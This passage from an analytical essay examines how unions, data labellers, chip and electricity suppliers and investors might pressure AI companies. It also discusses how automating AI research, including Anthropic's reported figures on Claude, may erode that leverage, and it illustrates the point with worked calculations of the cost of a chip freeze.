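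American law bars unions from striking to make their employer stop doing business with another company. Turbine workers could strike for higher wages from GE Vernova, but not to make it stop supplying xAI until xAI admitted auditors. Carroll's own demands are much broader, covering automation, the climate and the use of the companies' profits for social needs. GE Vernova could not grant most of them, and an AI company would not know what it had to do to end the strike.

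His plan would become more credible if workers at one plant won a contract and then showed that they could stop production. The Samsung union's membership grew almost ninefold in just over four months, so workers can organise quickly, but the new members joined for bonuses.

### Why construction unions support data centres

Construction unions already have the members and contracts that Carroll's organisers lack, and they want more data centres. Fortune (2026) reports estimates from two local organisations that data centres provide at least 40% of the hours worked by members of the building trades council in Columbus, Ohio, and at least half of those worked by members of an electricians' union in the Washington area. North America's Building Trades Unions, the umbrella organisation, had a record number of members and apprentices in 2025. Its president, Sean McGarvey, compares the growth to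 that of the 1950s. He also credits new power plants and the Biden administration's subsidies for factories and grid improvements.

Construction workers' jobs end when a building is finished, so their unions need a steady supply of new projects. A moratorium would immediately take work from their members. A session at the Labor Notes (2026) conference, a gathering of union activists, described the resulting conflict between construction workers, who see a rare chance to expand their unions, and the many other workers who fear higher bills, water shortages, pollution and the loss of their own jobs.

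The building trades could make demands without opposing the projects. Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) argues that public hostility to AI puts them in a good position to bargain with AI companies over safety, job protection and the distribution of profits. A developer can't easily replace hundreds of electricians. In Epoch AI's model of a one-gigawatt data centre, a month's delay after the owner has installed the servers would cost about $660 million, with no revenue to offset it.

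Unions on large American projects often sign agreements not to strike until the work is finished, so they would need to make their demands before signing. They could ask the developer for a binding commitment from its tenant, for example that the tenant will publish its safety tests before using the site. The union would lose little if the developer accepted, but its members would lose the work if the developer refused and hired non-union contractors. Union leaders therefore have good reason to ask for wages and apprenticeships instead.

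### Data labellers in Kenya

AI companies also need people to label data. These workers mark objects in pictures, compare a chatbot's answers, and sort examples of abuse to train filters that detect it. OpenAI wanted such a filter before it released ChatGPT.

Billy Perrigo reported in Time magazine in January 2023 that OpenAI had hired the outsourcing company Sama for some of this work. Sama's employees in Nairobi read and labelled graphic descriptions of child sexual abuse, murder and torture, and took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. Sama ended the work in February 2022, eight months early. Losing this supplier evidently did not stop OpenAI from releasing ChatGPT that November.

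Labellers are easy to replace because much of the work needs only a computer, a common language and some brief training. Companies can send it to another contractor or another country. Remotasks, a labelling platform owned by the American company Scale AI, abruptly stopped offering work in Kenya in March 2024. Labellers also can't disrupt production the way memory-chip workers can, because models already in service keep running if labels arrive a week late. Doctors, lawyers and programmers who check specialised answers are harder to replace, but many work alone as freelancers and may never meet the colleagues they would have to strike with.

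Attempts to organise have met quick resistance. Daniel Motaung worked for Sama in Nairobi, deciding which violent or abusive Facebook posts to remove, a job related to data labelling. He lost his job in 2019 after trying to form a union. In May 2023 more than 150 people who had worked on content for Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT voted in Nairobi to establish the African Content Moderators Union. The vote did not oblige the technology companies or their contractors to bargain with the union.

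The workers have made more progress in court. Motaung sued Sama and Meta, Facebook's owner, in 2022. More than 180 other moderators sued the following year, after losing their jobs when Sama stopped doing moderation. They said a new contractor, Majorel, had refused to hire them because they had worked for Sama. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over it because it was a foreign company and did not employ the moderators. In September 2024, Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled that the cases against Meta could proceed.

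That ruling allows a court that can order compensation to question Meta, a form of accountability that Samsung's workers never sought. It did not decide whether Meta had treated anyone unlawfully, and it concerns working conditions, not the safety of AI models. The moderators relied on employment and constitutional law after losing their jobs, when they could no longer refuse to work. A bill introduced in Kenya's Senate later in 2024 would make it harder for others to do the same, by making the local outsourcing company responsible for such claims instead of its foreign client.

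## Whether the leverage lasts as AI improves

Some writers expect most workers to lose their power over employers as AI improves, beginning with the researchers who build it. Others expect AI companies to depend more on outsiders, because larger systems need more chips, electricity and money. Both could be right, since they are mostly talking about different inputs. A threat to withhold one of these inputs is better made now if it will be weaker in two years.

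### Why workers may be running out of time

AI companies can't yet train better models without their researchers, but those researchers are building systems that could do their jobs. If they succeed, Lovely tells them, "your leverage goes away first, then ours". In his account, researchers lose their leverage once AI can do all of AI research and development, because companies could then buy chips instead of hiring some of the most expensive workers in the world. When he wrote in May 2026, there was growing talk that this might happen within the year, but he expected it to take longer.

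*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends this reasoning to whole societies. People influence companies and governments explicitly when they vote, strike or boycott. They also have implicit influence, which may matter more. Companies need workers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so both have reason to treat people tolerably well even when nobody makes a demand. If AI does these jobs, people lose their implicit influence and some of their explicit influence too. A union can't threaten much if the employer can replace its members with AI, and people without wages have little spending to withhold.

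The argument also applies to permits and export licences. A governor may block data centres because voters want them blocked. Kulveit and colleagues worry that a state living on taxes from AI profits would have less reason to listen to those voters. Sharing out the profits wouldn't fully solve the problem, because people who live on state payments need the state more than it needs them.

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares such a state with one funded by oil. Governments with large oil revenues can neglect their people, because schools and hospitals don't make the wells produce more. But some oil states have treated their people much better than others. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person, and each had the same autocrat for decades. Between 1971 and 2010, child mortality in Oman fell from 159 to 9 deaths per thousand births, while infant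 mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Norway, which was a stable democracy with a capable civil service before it found oil, shared the wealth widely.

Drago and Laine cite research that explains such differences partly by the threats rulers think they face. People who add little to the economy can therefore keep some power if they have strong institutions or can threaten the government. This is a reason to use leverage over AI companies to win laws and permanent oversight bodies, which might outlast the leverage.

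*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of gradual disempowerment and identifies their shared assumption that AI progress continues without interruption. Withholding chips or electricity could interrupt that progress, and if it did, workers would keep their leverage for longer. The two sides of this disagreement therefore can't be judged entirely separately.

### How much AI research AI already does

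Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's measurements of its own work. The results differ greatly depending on whether the company measures how much code its model Claude writes, how much research Claude leads, or how much work gets done without people.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and not their value. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median answer was that AI made them about four times as productive, which the company also thought somewhat too high. By August, Anthropic believed that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not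 yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Research may have sped up less than code output partly because people still have to check the code. The Decoder reports that human review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

The figures for research are lower. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes an index that Anthropic published in September, with a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, but no area measured had reached AL5.

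Anthropic's experiments show a similar division of labour. Its researchers gave a group of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and decided how to score the answers. The agents' method also did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

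Anthropic also tested the judgement of several models by asking them what to do next at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Another copy of Claude judged the suggestion from Anthropic's best model of April 2026 to be better than the researcher's 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of the previous November. The test included only moments when the researchers had done badly, so it doesn't show that the model has better judgement than they do.

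OpenAI made a similar claim in September, when it said it had created an "automated research intern", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. The word "intern" suggests that the system still needs supervision.

Outsiders can't yet check most of these figures. Anthropic built its index from Slack messages and other internal records, and published it two months before selling shares to the public, when evidence of rapid progress could have helped the sale. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company plans to give outside evaluators access similar to its employees'. Until the evaluators publish their findings, the figures are better evidence for Lovely's view of where research is heading than for any particular date. An increase from under 1% to 26% in six months is very fast, but Anthropic says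 Claude still lags well behind people at choosing goals, which may take longer to automate than running experiments.

### Smaller groups with more power

Automation can increase some researchers' power before eliminating it. Suppose AI does nine-tenths of a project a hundred times faster than people did, while people do the rest at their old speed. The project now takes about 11% of the time it used to (0.1 + 0.9/100), and the people's part takes up more than nine-tenths of that. If they stop working, the whole project soon stops. They would have what Silver calls workplace bargaining power, and a dozen people can agree on a demand more easily than a thousand.

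As AI improves, a mass walkout becomes less of a threat to an AI company. When nine-tenths of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave in 2023, the company could not have carried on with the rest. It might have managed if each person who stayed could have used AI to direct ten times as much work. Power would move from the workforce as a whole to the few people who decide which experiments to run. They are probably close to management and hold valuable shares, so they may be less willing to use that power.

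This is a problem for slow forms of organisation. The DeepMind union could wait a year or more for recognition. Claude went from leading almost none of Anthropic's research to leading a quarter of it in half that time. Kulveit and colleagues also expect companies to stop training people for work they think AI will soon do. That could make experienced researchers scarcer for a while, but it would later leave fewer people able to replace or check the AI.

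Factory and construction workers will probably keep their leverage longer than researchers, perhaps by some years. Drago and Laine think capable robots are further away than AI that can do office work, and that companies may keep paying people for manual jobs in the meantime. Each new data centre also needs electricians and memory chips.

### What a freeze on new chips would cost

If companies replace researchers with AI, they need more chips to run it. Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August, according to Mint. Anthropic writes that large-scale research progress depends mostly on tools and resources, which determine how many experiments a company can run and how quickly. It also acknowledges that a sudden loss of computing power or electricity would slow progress.

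Drago and Laine likewise expect power to concentrate among AI companies, their home governments, and the suppliers of chips, robots and electricity. Few of these suppliers answer to the public, so they could use their leverage only for their own benefit.

Better algorithms work in the opposite direction, because they let a company get the same result with less computing. Researchers measure the combined effect as "effective compute", the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. The following example uses illustrative round numbers for the growth rates.

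Suppose a company's computing power grows fivefold each year and its algorithms become three times as efficient. Its effective compute then grows 5 × 3 = 15-fold a year. If suppliers refuse it new chips for a year, its effective compute grows only threefold, through better algorithms. At the normal pace, that growth would have taken ln 3 / ln 15 = 0.41 years, where ln is the natural logarithm. The freeze therefore sets the company back 1 − 0.41 = 0.59 years, or about seven months.

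If efficiency grows sixfold a year instead, effective compute normally grows 30-fold a year. The company still makes 0.53 years of progress (ln 6 / ln 30) during the freeze and loses 0.47 years, a little under six months.

The most important assumption is that efficiency gains continue without new computing for experiments. Researchers find better algorithms partly by trying out many ideas, and a growing company can try more each year. Barnett and Scher list how much this progress depends on computing among their open questions. They also ask whether a shortage might speed it up, since researchers would have more reason to economise. The answer makes a large difference:

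| Efficiency gain in a normal year | Efficiency gain during the freeze | Progress lost |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4 times (the shortage spurs research) | 0.49 years |
| 3 times | 3 times (no effect) | 0.59 years |
| 3 times | 1.7 times (half the usual pace) | 0.80 years |
| 3 times | None | 1 year |
| 6 times | 6 times (no effect) | 0.47 years |
| 6 times | 2.4 times (half the usual pace) | 0.74 years |
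| 6 times | None | 1 year |

The calculation also assumes that:

- effective compute is a good measure of progress;
- the freeze begins without warning and has no leaks;
- the installed chips keep working, and the company doesn't move any of them from serving customers to research;
- growth returns to its old rate after the freeze, with no backlog of chips to help the company catch up.

A freeze on chip supplies would set a company back less if it had stockpiled chips or could smuggle them in, and four years of export controls on China suggest that some smuggling is likely. But a longer freeze would do more damage. If efficiency tripled each year, a two-year freeze would set the company back by 1.19 years, and it would need many years to replace TSMC or ASML.

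Faster efficiency gains do less to protect a company from losing its chip supply if its competitors can still buy chips. After a year, the company would have a fifth as much computing as a competitor that started level and kept buying, whether efficiency grew threefold or sixfold in that time. It would be fewer months behind at sixfold only because everyone would be moving faster. The threat to withhold chips from one company may therefore remain strong for as long as computing decides who leads.

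Rising efficiency does more to undermine attempts to keep a particular capability out of reach. If training a certain model takes 100,000 chips today, it would take about 3,700 in three years if efficiency triples each year, and about 460 if it rises sixfold each year. The new American rule on rented chips begins at the equivalent of roughly 750 Nvidia H100s. If the 100,000 chips were H100s, a training run far above the limit now would fall below it within three years in the faster case. For this reason, Barnett and Scher expect that governments may have to monitor more and more of the world's computing. They also note that progress could slow as good ideas become harder to find.

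### Chips that are already running

A company could keep using its installed chips during a freeze on new ones, but not during a power cut. If all its sites lost power, it would make no progress, however good its algorithms were.

Better algorithms also make a power cut more harmful. If the same chips do three times as much useful work next year, the company will lose three times as much work for each hour without electricity. Efficiency can therefore strengthen the threat to cut power while weakening the threat to withhold new chips.

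Nobody is likely to cut off all of a large company's sites at once, though. With the growth rates in the first example, a company that lost a tenth of its computing would fall behind by ln(10/9) / ln 15 = 0.04 years, or about two weeks. Losing half would set it back about three months. Whoever controls the electricity could do the most immediate damage, but utilities have a duty to serve, so cutting off a company may rarely be lawful.

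### Revenue in place of investors

Investors lose leverage when customers bring in enough money to pay for growth. Suppose a developer takes in $50 billion a year and spends $70 billion, so it needs $20 billion from outside. If its revenue triples while its spending only doubles, it has $10 billion left over and can ignore investors. If both triple, it needs $60 billion from outside.

In 2026, large AI companies often spent more than they earned. OpenAI expects to keep burning cash in 2027 even if its revenue triples, and even Alphabet has sold new shares. A company with high revenue therefore still depends on investors if it commits money to chips and buildings faster than it earns it. A company that stopped expanding could end that dependence much sooner, but it might lose its place at the frontier.

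As their revenue grows, AI companies also come to depend less on investors and more on customers. Hospitals and government departments could then set the conditions that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose. Ordinary consumers could refuse to buy, but Kulveit and colleagues expect them to have less to spend if AI takes their jobs. Drago and Laine think AI companies might eventually trade mostly with other companies and governments. Much of AI developers' revenue would come from replacing paid workers, so workers and investors could lose leverage at the same time. Control over electricity would still provide leverage, because AI companies need it to run the models that earn their revenue.

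### The likely direction for each input

These judgements cover roughly the next three years. None of the confidence levels is high, because measurements of automated research are new and no company has yet gone through a complete freeze or power cut.

| Input | Direction of its holders' leverage | Confidence | What would reverse the judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and engineering staff | Falling for the workforce as a whole; possibly rising for a few people who set the direction | Medium | Outside evaluators find that the share of research AI leads has stopped growing for a year |
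| Factory and construction workers | Rising while the building boom lasts | Medium | Orders fall, or robots take over skilled work on sites and production lines |
| New chips, withheld from one company | Steady | Medium | A company that gets no new chips for a year keeps up with competitors that do |
| New chips, withheld to keep a given capability out of reach | Falling | Medium | The computing needed to match an existing model stops falling |
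| Electricity for running sites | Rising | Medium | Most large sites can run for months on their own power, or companies can move work elsewhere within hours |
| New building sites | Uncertain; rising if several states set the same conditions | Low | Developers refused in one state keep moving to another with little delay |
| Capital for specialist developers | Falling where revenue grows faster than spending | Low | Spending pulls ahead again, and developers must return to investors with little cash left |
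| Capital for technology groups | Slightly rising from a low level | Low | The groups cut their building plans and pay for them out of profits again |
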